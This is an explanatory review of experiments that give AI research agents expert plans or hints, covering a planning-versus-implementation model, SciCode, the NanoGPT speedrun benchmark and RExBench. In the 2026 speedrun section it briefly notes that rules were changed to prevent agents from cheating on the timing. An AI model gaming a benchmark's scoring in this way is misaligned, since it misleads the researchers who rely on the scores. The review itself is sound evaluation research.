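# Giving AI research agents expert plans or hints to separate planning from implementation

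## What a supplied plan tests, and how to read the gain

A research agent is a language model that runs code and experiments over many steps to complete a research task, such as predicting the toxicity of drugs from a dataset or reproducing a published result. A scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the program that gives the model tools, memory and a search procedure. An agent can fail because it picked a method that had no chance of working, or because it picked a good method and then wrote faulty code, and its final score does not distinguish the two. Several research groups, most of them in 2025 and 2026, have tried to separate these cases by running the same agent on the same task with and without a plan, hint or solution sketch, usually from human experts, and comparing the scores.

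An AI research agent's work falls roughly into three parts. Direction-setting is choosing which question, idea or method to pursue. Operationalization is turning a chosen method into a complete procedure, with every step and setting fixed. Implementation is writing, running and debugging the code that carries out the procedure. A developer who wants better agents needs to know the binding limitation, the ability whose improvement would raise the final score most. Someone who wants to delegate a project needs to know which parts still require a person. A supplied plan makes some of the agent's decisions for it, so the change in its score should help show how well it was making them.

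### Running the same task with and without a plan

In the unaided condition, the agent receives only the task and the data. In the second condition, it also receives a supplied plan, which here means any statement of what to do, from a one-line direction to a full procedure. When the plan covers only part of the solution, papers often call it a hint. The language model, scaffold, data, computing budget and scoring rule should all stay the same. The gain from the plan is the score with the supplied plan minus the score in the unaided condition. The remaining shortfall is full marks minus the score with the supplied plan. Experimenters usually write the plan from a reference solution, which is the human solution they also used to build the task and often the scoring scale.

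The design assumes that choosing a plan and carrying it out can fail separately. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) offers some direct evidence for this. On ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, task success rose from 0.48 with a general-purpose executor to 0.92 when each type of plan had an executor built for it, but the language models still did not reliably select the strongest type of plan for a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a task that measures execution alone. The model receives a dictionary of keys and values, then, on each turn, the keys to look up, and only has to retrieve the values and keep a running sum. Because the experimenters supply both the plan and the knowledge, any error must be an error of execution.

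Comparing an agent given a plan with an unaided agent doesn't show whether a gain comes from having someone else's plan or from having an explicit plan at all. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) separated the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by keeping one small open model (Qwen3-Coder-30B) and one scaffold (Claude Code) and changing only the source of the plan. The model resolved 42.8% of issues with no plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper credits the whole 15-point rise to plan quality, but about a third of the rise appeared when the model wrote its own plan, which suggests that plan quality doesn't explain all of it. The planner could also spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the executor's 100 turns began, so a plan included the results of extra reading. These plans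 came from language models and the tasks are software repairs, not research, but the same ambiguity applies when the planner is human.

A planning turn can also lower a model's score. For *SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 371 questions about tables in scientific papers and a step-by-step plan for answering each. Four open models answered directly, then from a plan of their own, then from the expert plan. Qwen3-30B scored 44.7% directly, 34.8% from its own plan and 45.3% from the expert plan. The expert plan's score was therefore 0.6 points higher than answering directly and 10.5 points higher than using the model's own plan. The first figure is the gain as defined above. The second compares a good plan with a poor one, and both of those scores already include any accuracy lost by working from a written plan.

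### How much the plan decides

Supplied plans vary a great deal in detail, and each step up in detail removes further decisions from the agent.

| Supplied plan | What the agent receives | Decisions taken away | Work left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A question or idea worth pursuing | Which idea to pursue | Choosing a method, working out the procedure, writing the code |
| Method name | The technique to use | The choice of method as well | Working out the procedure, writing the code |
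| Sketch | The main steps, with gaps | The outline of the procedure as well | Filling in missing steps and settings, writing the code |
| Full procedure | Every step, formula and setting | All of operationalization | Writing, running and debugging the code |
| Pseudocode | The procedure in a form close to code | Much of the program's structure as well | Translating into working code, running and debugging it |

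*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents each research problem at four levels of guidance, and one task that it prints in full shows how they differ. The agent receives recorded snapshots of a two-dimensional field that forms irregular patterns, and it must predict the field at a later time. If the prompt states only the goal, the agent has to work out what kind of equation governs the field and how to solve it numerically. A more detailed prompt describes the class of equation, recommends spectral methods with a time-stepping scheme suited to stiff problems, and names several such schemes. The agent still has to write down the equation, pick a scheme and choose the settings. The most detailed prompt gives the governing equation, the Fourier operators, the rule for removing aliasing errors and the update formulas for each time step. The remaining work is close to transcription,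 though it is long and leaves many chances for error.

Some experiments test one level on this scale and others test several. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), for example, offers hints in three formats, ranging from pseudocode to paper-style descriptions. The level affects how to interpret a gain. If an agent scores higher when given a full procedure, it may have been choosing bad methods, or choosing good ones but failing to work out the details. Giving it only the name of a method helps only with the first problem.

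### Two forerunners from 2024

Two earlier benchmarks let evaluators switch expert help on and off. The help was more knowledge than instructions, so neither benchmark tests planning alone.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 coding problems drawn from natural scientists' working scripts and divided into 338 subproblems. Scientists wrote optional background notes giving the relevant theory and reasoning steps. Tian and colleagues consider a problem without the notes to be a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding, and a problem with them to be mainly a test of coding and following instructions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of main problems without the notes and 12.3% with them, and its score on subproblems rose from 26.0% to 35.4%. All ten models tested improved on both measures.

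The gain was much smaller in *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers. For each task, experts supplied up to three pieces of knowledge, such as the meaning of a term, a formula or an example of how to use a software tool. Counting the best of three runs on each task, the success rate of the best agent, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 32.4% to 34.3%, a difference of two tasks. Other agents' scores changed more. GPT-4o in the OpenHands scaffold rose from 19.6% to 27.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B in the same scaffold fell from 6.9% to 2.9%.

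Zhou and colleagues object that this kind of with-or-without comparison does not distinguish help choosing a method from help carrying it out. The criticism is fair for ScienceAgentBench, where one note may recommend a technique and another may show how to call a function.

### A model with two chances

A little arithmetic helps in reading such numbers. The following model is an illustration, and no real agent obeys it exactly. Suppose that an agent picks a workable plan with chance *p*, and that it implements a workable plan successfully with chance *q*. An unaided agent has to do both, so its score is

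*s*₀ = *pq*.

If the experimenters supply a correct plan, the agent only has to implement it, and its score is

*s*₁ = *q*.

Dividing the first by the second gives *p* = *s*₀/*s*₁. Two observed scores therefore yield estimates of both chances.

Perfect planning would set *p* to 1 and lift the unaided score to *q*. Perfect implementation would set *q* to 1 and lift it to *p*. Planning is therefore the binding limitation when *q* exceeds *p*, which is the same as saying that *s*₁² exceeds *s*₀. Small improvements follow the same rule, since one extra percentage point of *p* adds *q* points to the score in proportion, and one extra percentage point of *q* adds *p*. (An equal *relative* improvement in either, say a tenth more of each, raises the score by the same amount, so the comparison does depend on measuring improvement in points.)

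An agent that scores 0.10 unaided and 0.40 with a plan has *q* = 0.40 and *p* = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Perfect planning would raise its score to 0.40, while perfect implementation would raise it only to 0.25, so planning limits the agent more. But the fourfold rise doesn't show that the agent implements well, because 60% of its attempts still fail when it has a correct plan.

The gain is how much perfect planning would improve the agent's performance if nothing else changed, and the remaining shortfall is how far short the agent would still fall. Neither number alone is enough to identify what is holding the agent back, as a few invented cases show.

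| Unaided score | Score with plan | Gain | Remaining shortfall | *p* | *q* | Binding limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Planning |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Implementation |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Implementation |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | Planning |

The top two agents have the same shortfall and the bottom two have the same gain, but the agents in each pair have opposite weaknesses. Rearranging the condition above shows that planning is the binding limitation when the gain is larger than *s*₁(1 − *s*₁), the score with the plan multiplied by the remaining shortfall. This product never exceeds 0.25, so under the model a gain of more than 25 points always points to planning. Interpreting a smaller gain also requires knowing the score with the plan.

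The SciCode result illustrates the rule. Background notes nearly tripled the share of main problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, and Tian and colleagues took the improvement across models as a sign that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning. That reading is consistent with the model of *p* and *q*, which puts *p* at about 0.37 and *q* at only 0.12. But perfect implementation would have raised the score to 37%, compared with 12% for perfect knowledge.

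Wang and colleagues examined the same distinction for individual questions by checking which ones a model failed with its own plan but answered correctly with an expert plan. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did so on about 12% of all questions and failed more than 65% with either plan. An ordinary error analysis had suggested that correct plans would help more. Among 98 wrong answers by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 73% began with a misunderstanding of the question, which a correct plan would seem to prevent. But that analysis recorded only the first fatal error in each answer, and an agent that gets past that error may well make another. The two results come from different language models, so they are not strictly comparable, but they do suggest that counting first errors is a poor substitute for rerunning the task with the plan supplied.

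### What the model takes for granted

The first assumption is that research has only two stages, planning and implementation. It has at least three, and operationalization, which turns a method into a procedure, counts as planning or implementation depending on how detailed the supplied plan is. Suppose an agent chooses a good method with probability 0.8, turns a good method into a sound procedure with probability 0.4, and implements a sound procedure with probability 0.7. Unaided, it scores 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.22. Given the method name, it scores 0.28, and implementation looks like the weaker stage. Given the full procedure, it scores 0.70, and planning looks like the weaker stage. The agent's weakest step is operationalization, which the first test counts as part of *q* and the second as part of *p*.

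The model also assumes that the agent can implement its own plans as easily as the supplied one. This assumption can fail, as ScienceAgentBench shows. With expert knowledge, the share of the best agent's programs that ran without error and saved their output correctly fell from 92.2% to 86.3%, even though its success rate rose slightly. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The expert notes named specialist tools that the agents knew poorly, and the agents made mistakes in calling them, whereas without the notes they would have used familiar libraries. Also, some of the programs written without the notes ran cleanly only because they did nothing useful, such as saving an empty figure. When a supplied plan is harder to implement than the agent's own, *s*₁ is too low and *s*₀/*s*₁ overstates the agent's planning skill. If the supplied plan lowers the score, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B above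 and as the reference solution did on InnovatorBench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, the ratio is greater than 1 and can't be a probability.

A plan that is better in general may also be worse for a particular agent. In the software experiment, plans by Claude Opus 4.5 produced scores of 54.2% to 56.0%, below the 57.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans, although Opus was the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have left out steps that a small executor needed, or that Sonnet's style suited the scaffold better, but they did not test either explanation.

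The opposite error arises when the plan contains help with implementation. Part of the improvement then belongs to *q*, but the formula counts all of it as a gain from planning. Pseudocode is the obvious risk, but explanatory notes can have the same effect. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three recent models failed without the scientists' notes and passed with them. Some failures were gaps in knowledge that the notes were meant to fill. In one problem the models used the wrong momentum transfer for backscattered light, and in another each of the three derived a different and inconsistent equation. But in a molecular-dynamics problem the models already had the right method and made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a half-step twice, and the notes served as a check on the code. In another problem all three models replaced an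 unusual formulation with the textbook one, although the problem statement had given the unusual one explicitly. Repeating it in the notes prevented this error, and that kind of help is hard to classify as either planning or implementation.

The same audit shows that the remaining shortfall also includes scoring errors. Hu and colleagues found 263 defects in SciCode's test problems, of which 192 caused the scoring to reject correct solutions, and these affected 91% of the main problems. With background notes, GPT-5.5 solved 20.3% of main problems on the original version and 90.6% on the corrected one. Without notes, it solved 65.6% of the corrected problems. On the corrected version, the formula gives a *p* of 0.72 and a *q* of 0.91, so missing knowledge limits the agent more than implementation does. On the original version, *q* would be only 0.20, and if *p* had been the same, a reader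 would have blamed implementation. Faulty scoring lowers the scores in both conditions, so it can leave their ratio, *p*, unchanged while making implementation look worse than it is. The audit re-ran only newer models, so it is unknown how far this affected the 2024 results.

Finally, the scores have to behave like probabilities. A pass-or-fail score on a single attempt comes close, but the best of three attempts does not, and neither does a score that awards partial credit, where 0.40 may mean that every attempt got 40% of the way. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can also bias the estimates. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *p* and *q* both at 0.9, and half are hard, with both at 0.1. The average score is 0.41 unaided and 0.50 with a plan, so the formula puts *p* at 0.82 and *q* at 0.50. Implementation then looks like the main limitation, although the agent is equally good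 at both on every task. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and a task that is hard to plan is often hard to implement too, so this error will tend to make implementation look like the weaker ability.

The distortion affects only the estimate for perfect implementation. In the example, perfect planning would bring the agent to 0.50, which is its measured score with the supplied plan. Perfect implementation would also bring it to 0.50, and the figure of 0.82 comes entirely from the division. Experiments that supply plans don't measure how an agent would score with its own plan and flawless implementation. Measuring that would require letting the agent choose the plan and giving the coding to someone who makes no mistakes.

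## Reproducing NanoGPT training records with three kinds of hint

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text held back from training, falls to 3.28. Contestants may choose their own training method. Each new record comes with its code, and the next contestant usually starts from there. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the contest's history in April and counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

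Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark from the first 21 records. In each task, the agent receives the script behind one record and has to make it faster, with the next human record as the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues left out one record because its speedup came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the library the scripts use, which left 19 tasks.

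### Three descriptions of the same improvement

The agent works either unaided or with a hint describing the changes behind the next record. The hint comes as pseudocode, as a plain-language description, or as a mini-paper with an abstract, methods and results. Zhao and colleagues also tried the pseudocode with the description, and all three together, which makes six conditions including the unaided one. The hints present the human contestants' ideas, mostly in the wording of DeepSeek-R1, one of the four language models they tested. It drafted every hint from the contestants' code and change notes, and people then checked and corrected the drafts.

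The three formats don't run neatly from vague to detailed. The instructions for writing the pseudocode told R1 to avoid implementation details. To write the mini-paper, R1 received the other two hints and had to include the pseudocode. In the first task, the human solution changed how the model encodes word order and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The pseudocode calls for a final phase in which the learning rate falls, and the mini-paper also gives the length of that phase (2,000 steps) and the peak rate (0.0018). Every format describes the improvement to make, but an agent given the pseudocode has to work out more of the settings itself.

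The human check didn't catch every error. The plain-language hint for the same task describes a 20% rise in the learning rate, from 0.0015 to 0.0018, as a threefold increase. Some of the agents' failures may therefore come from faulty hints, though it is unclear how many.

The conditions also differed in more than the hint. The unaided prompt included instructions to consider ideas, break them into steps and write pseudocode before coding. The hinted prompt omitted this planning stage and required only finished code. The comparison is therefore between a supplied plan and one the agent had to write itself, and the previous section showed that writing a plan can raise or lower a model's score.

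### Scoring and search

The score is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR). If the starting script takes *t*₀ seconds, the next human record takes *t*₁, and the agent's script takes *t*ₐ, then

FSR = (*t*₀ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₀ − *t*₁).

Suppose the starting record is 400 seconds and the next is 300. An agent that reaches 360 seconds has saved 40 seconds, compared with the human contestant's 100, so its FSR is 0.4. An unchanged script scores 0, a slower one scores below 0, and one that beats the next record scores above 1. Zhao and colleagues reran the human scripts on their own machines so that both sets of times came from the same hardware.

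The benchmark score is the average FSR over the 19 tasks, so each task counts equally however much time the human record saved. By the contest's official times, the record saved 13.6 minutes on the first task and about 3.5 seconds on the last. One second of random variation in timing would change the FSR by about 0.001 on the first task and by almost 0.3 on the last. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but scores on the later tasks remain much less precise than scores on the earlier ones.

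The scaffold extends AIDE, an existing program that searches through versions of a piece of code. At each step, the language model edits a script, the scaffold runs it on eight H100s, and the model summarizes the result for use in later steps. Every run had a budget of 20 steps. The experimenters compared five ways of spending it:

- Flat search makes 20 separate attempts from the starting script and keeps the best.
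- Tree search makes one first attempt, then repeatedly produces three new versions of the best script so far.
- Forest search does the same but begins with three first attempts.
- AIDE also begins with three, then makes one new version at a time. Half the time it tries to repair a broken script instead of improving the best one.
- Multi-AIDE combines the repair steps with three new versions at a time.

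With four models, five search methods, six conditions, 19 tasks and three repetitions, the experiment came to 6,840 agent runs.

### Which hints helped

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best hinted agent recovered 46%, using o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model) with multi-AIDE and all three hints. The table averages the published scores over the five search methods.

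| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and description | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that pseudocode is the most useful single format rests almost entirely on the table's results for o3-mini, which scored at least twice as high with pseudocode as with either other format. Gemini did about equally well with any hint, and Claude did better with the mini-paper. The format affected o3-mini's scores far more than the search method did. With pseudocode, they stayed between 0.40 and 0.43 under all five methods.

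Adding more hints to the pseudocode usually lowered o3-mini's score. Under flat search, it fell from 0.40 with pseudocode alone to 0.24 with all three hints. The exception was a score of 0.46 under multi-AIDE, but that is only 0.03 above pseudocode alone, which is within the variation between repetitions. R1, by contrast, generally scored lower with any single hint than with none, but all three together raised its average score to 0.34. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini handles long prompts poorly and that R1 benefits from them, but they didn't test this directly.

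The results for R1 and o3-mini make it harder to interpret the gain from hints as a measure of planning. The mini-paper already includes the pseudocode and draws on the description, so an agent with all three hints has little more information than an agent with the mini-paper alone. Yet R1's average rose from 0.13 with the mini-paper alone to 0.34 with all three hints, and o3-mini's rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Most of that rise must come from how the prompt presents the information, because the choice of improvement is the same in both conditions. An experiment that used only the mini-paper would have shown a much smaller gain.

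Averages also hide how much the agents' results varied from run to run. When Zhao and colleagues calculated interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the runs, Gemini's and Claude's scores dropped close to zero. Claude's average came from a minority of runs with large speedups, while many others crashed.

### Improvements that agents could not rebuild

Agents recovered less of the speedup on later records, which tend to involve more complicated changes. Record 12 was especially hard. The contestant replaced the model's attention code, which determines how each word draws on earlier words, with FlexAttention, a PyTorch module for writing efficient custom attention patterns. This cut training time by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR classifies the idea as shallow, because the contestant essentially moved existing code to a new library. But PyTorch released FlexAttention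 only in August 2024, possibly after the training data of R1 and o3-mini ended.

To test whether the models scored poorly because they lacked knowledge of FlexAttention, Zhao and colleagues added material from the blog post that introduced it, including usage examples. Scores fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07 for R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini. Even with a description of the change and instructions for the tool, the models recovered less than a tenth of the speedup. An idea that is easy for a person to have and describe can be hard for an agent to implement, so the depth of an idea is a poor guide to how much a hint will help.

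R1's trouble with single hints seems to have a related cause. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which is safe. With one, it attempted the more ambitious change, and Zhao and colleagues think this produced more faulty code. Here a correct plan lowers the score because it leads the agent to attempt changes it can't implement.

### What the shortfall implies about 2025 models

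Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models could not reliably reproduce known improvements, even from detailed descriptions. That conclusion is sound, since the best agent recovered less than half of the speedup. But the results don't show that implementation was the main limitation. In the model of *p* and *q*, an unaided score below 0.20 and a hinted score of 0.46 would put *p* below 0.43 and *q* at 0.46, so choosing an improvement (*p*) would be at least as weak as carrying it out (*q*). However, that model is a poor fit for a score that gives partial credit.

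The models also failed in different ways. Most of Claude's scripts crashed. Gemini's crashed less often than any other model's, but it still scored low, apparently because its code ran without producing the improvement described in the hint. A script can contain the right change and still score poorly if its settings are wrong, because the score depends on how long the model takes to reach the target loss. One contestant told METR (2026) that a later record needed only a one-line change to the code, and that nearly all of the five hours went into tuning. A hint that names the change but omits the settings leaves the agent to do this tuning within 20 attempts, so part of the shortfall comes from operationalization.

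Errors also built up when an agent had to continue from its own code. In a separate test, o3-mini received all three hints for each successive record but started from the script it had produced for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup and about 20% of the second, whereas it recovered 60% of the second when it started from the human script. By the third record it recovered nothing. The main benchmark does not measure this weakness because the agent starts every task from a clean human script.

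### Agents on the speedrun in 2026

Speedrun experiments in 2026 used much stronger models but did not repeat the hint comparison. They show whether agents can now write working code for this kind of task and how far they get without a human plan.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, separated ideas from code by building an automated executor, which has a language model turn an idea in ordinary language into code changes and then runs the training. On a modified version of the speedrun, 90% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet executed them itself, and 78% did when GPT-5 executed them. Crashes therefore seem to have become much less of a problem, but a valid result shows only that the code ran, and the code may not have carried out the idea faithfully. The ideas were also the models' own, and these may be easier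 to code than the changes behind human records.

Most of the ideas ran, but they didn't bring the agent close to the human record. Claude 4.5 Opus searched through ten rounds of 80 ideas, learning from the results of each round, and cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. That time falls between the fourth and fifth records of the original contest, and the best human time was 2.1 minutes at that point. Si and colleagues had changed some rules to prevent cheating, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the rule changes to explain.

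METR started agents from record 78, at about 86 seconds, and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and computing over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no improvement that survived retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that a human contestant needs roughly 16 hours for each 1%. The newer agents could do demanding engineering. GPT-5.5 examined the timing of its training steps, found that data loading was slow and rewrote it. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of its changes, but described most of what the agents did as adjusting settings. A 1% gain is also much harder to find after 78 records than after ten, so these figures can't be compared with the 20% from 2025.

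Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) comes closer to testing human ideas directly. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, used a separate track of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights) and related settings. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read other contestants' public submissions. After about 10,000 training runs, the Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. In another phase, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

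This is the reverse of the 2025 result. These agents could implement published human ideas well enough to combine them into a new record, but they failed when they had to supply the ideas. The comparison is imperfect because the novelty rule banned everything already published, including methods that an unaided agent might have remembered or rediscovered, so it was stricter than an ordinary unaided condition. The people running the experiment also intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress.

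Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test on the same track, with 153 runs by 18 models, all without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. These percentages are calculated the same way as FSR, but the tasks are very different. Counting steps removes the hardware-related programming that made records such as FlexAttention hard. The winning run also lasted almost nine days. After 24 hours it had reached 3,010 steps, closing about 41% of the gap, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

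GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the runs where it could read human submissions and 3,234 in the runs where it couldn't. The first figure came after a much longer effort, so human ideas explain only an unknown part of the gap. The gap is still consistent with the model's main weakness having moved from writing code to deciding what code to write.

In the later test, Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Strong models differed from weak ones in how they judged their experiments, not in planning or implementation alone. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after other parts of the script had changed. Weaker ones gave up on an idea after a single run or took their own crashes as proof that it was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization method because of scaling bugs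 in its own code. The division into planning and implementation doesn't allow for the way an implementation error can lead an agent to choose the wrong direction. A hint would hide weakness at judging experiments, because an agent that already knows a change works doesn't need to detect a small improvement in noisy results.

Models from 2026 are therefore probably much better at rebuilding known improvements, but only a new run with hints could show how much difficulty remains. Repeating the original benchmark would not settle this, because newer models have memorized the answers. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about the speedrun, both named specific records from the benchmark's range. In an earlier run that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with the one behind record 14. An agent with this knowledge has part of the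 hint before being given any, so the gain from hints would shrink even if the agent were no better at finding ideas.

Newer records would avoid the problem for a while, because none of the models METR questioned knew of any record after number 78, and contestants had set four more by April 2026. But the improvements have become very small. One recent record lowered the official time from 86.10 to 85.58 seconds. An experimenter would have to repeat each run many times to distinguish a successful reproduction of that gain from timing noise.

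## Extending published papers with human-written hints: RExBench

In the speedrun benchmark, hints specified which improvement to make. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead gave every agent a published paper, its code and written instructions for a new experiment that extends the paper, and the agent had to program the experiment. The hints added advice on where and how to change the code. Because agents had the research direction even without hints, a gain from the hints reflects help with operationalization and implementation.

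The benchmark contains 12 extensions, mostly of papers about language models. Edwards and colleagues published it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision, which covers more models than the 2025 original.

### From instructions to a scored result

Experts wrote the instructions and coded a reference solution for each task, and they keep the solution private so that future models can't train on it. The agent edits the paper's original code and submits a patch, a file listing its changes. Edwards and colleagues apply the patch, run the code for up to 12 hours and compare its numerical results with those of the reference solution. An attempt succeeds if the results meet the task's criteria. The researchers also record whether the code ran at all and measure file recall, which is how many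 of the files changed in the reference solution were also changed by the agent.

Each language model worked in two scaffolds. In aider, the model picks files from a list and writes all its edits at once. In OpenHands, it can search the code, read files and revise its edits over up to 250 steps. Edwards and colleagues turned off Python in both, so no agent could test its code before submitting it.

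People wrote the hints at two levels of detail. A location hint helps the agent find what it needs, for example by naming the function to edit, pointing to the document that explains the settings, or repeating a value that is easy to miss, such as the ID number of a special token. A step-by-step hint breaks the reference solution into concrete steps, and agents that received it also received the location hint. Edwards and colleagues wanted the hints to confirm that the tasks were solvable and to show where the difficulty lay. They expected the step-by-step hint to raise success substantially.

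### One extension in detail

WinoDict, one of the 12 papers, tests whether a language model can learn a word from its definition. It takes sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, replaces a key word with an invented one and adds a definition. The extension uses real English words instead of invented ones, so the model must ignore a meaning it already knows. The hypothesis is that this is harder than learning an invented word and the difficulty may depend on how common the real word is.

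Edwards and colleagues print the full instruction for this task but give only general examples of the hints. The first row below condenses their instruction. The two hints are invented examples of what each level could add.

| Guidance | Content for the WinoDict extension |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Replace the target word with an English word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. Draw the words from four supplied frequency lists, using the most common 20%, the least common 20% or the whole list (35% instead of 20% for adjectives). Test the model Gemma 2 9B with five examples in the prompt and the definition at the end. Save three result files. |
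| Location hint (invented) | Edit the function that inserts the made-up words. The README explains how to set the number of examples. |
| Step-by-step hint (invented) | Load the four lists and cut each one to the required range. Identify the form of the original word. Draw a replacement, change it to that form and substitute it. Save one dataset for each frequency group, then run the existing evaluation on all three. |

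Besides the idea, the instruction already specifies the software libraries for changing a word's form, the template for placing definitions, and the output file names. The agent still has to understand how the existing code builds its dataset, decide where to add the new words, and write the program.

### Scores at each level of help

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Each figure covers 60 attempts, five on each task.

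| Model | OpenHands: no hint | Location | Step-by-step | aider: no hint | Location | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33 | 43 | 43 | 13 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 37 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 40 | 35 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 22 | 13 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| o1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (added later) | 42 | 62 | 50 | 23 | 13 | 22 |

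Across the seven models in OpenHands, the average success rate rose from 20% without hints to 30% with the location hint, then fell to 28% with the step-by-step hint. Of the 14 combinations of model and scaffold, five scored higher with the step-by-step hint than with the location hint alone, and seven scored lower.

Agents that failed every task unaided gained little from either hint. Edwards and colleagues infer that an agent needs some basic competence before it can use hints. The scaffold mattered at least as much as the hints. GPT-5 succeeded in 27% of attempts in OpenHands without hints, but in only 8% in aider with the full steps.

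The best result with hints in the paper's abstract is below 44%, but that figure omits Claude 4.5 Opus, which Edwards and colleagues tested after submitting the paper. Opus reached 62% with the location hint. It is the newest model in the hint experiment and was released in late 2025, so these results don't show how hard the tasks still are for models from 2026. Edwards later ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, on two of the tasks without comparing hint levels. It solved one in all three runs and the other in two of three, but the older Claude 4 Sonnet had already solved both in every run without hints.

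Some of the smaller differences between hint levels may be due to chance. On an earlier leaderboard from Edwards and colleagues, three runs of the same Claude model in OpenHands solved 17%, 25% and 33% of the tasks. Averaging five runs reduces this variation, but a gap of five points is still weak evidence of a real difference. The ten-point gain for Claude 4 Sonnet is only suggestive by itself, but other capable models in OpenHands had similar gains, which makes a real effect more likely.

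### Tasks where more detail did not help

The results for single tasks vary much more than the averages. One task extends a study of entity tracking, a language model's ability to follow how things change over a text. In OpenHands, the average success rate on this task rose from 6% without hints to 71% with the location hint, then fell to 23% with the step-by-step hint. The code ran in 77% of attempts with either hint, so the extra steps led to more wrong numbers rather than more crashes. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in all five attempts with the location hint and in none of the five with the step-by-step hint, although all ten programs ran.

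Edwards and colleagues examined a similar reversal on a task about the board game Othello. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands succeeded every time with no hint and with the location hint, but never with the step-by-step hint. The steps called for a particular helper function, which the agent couldn't use correctly. With less guidance, it had written the same logic itself. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded every time with the step-by-step hint, so the hint was not wrong.

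On the WinoDict task, the location hint helped agents find the right files but didn't make them much more successful. Average file recall in OpenHands rose from 24% to 64%, while success rose only from 20% to 23%. Claude 4 Sonnet's successes fell from three out of five to one out of five. File recall is an imperfect measure here because an agent can solve a task by creating new files or changing different ones from those in the reference solution. An agent that finds the right file must also find the right lines to edit. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes a test on 848 tasks from 203 open-source projects in which agents often failed at this second step.

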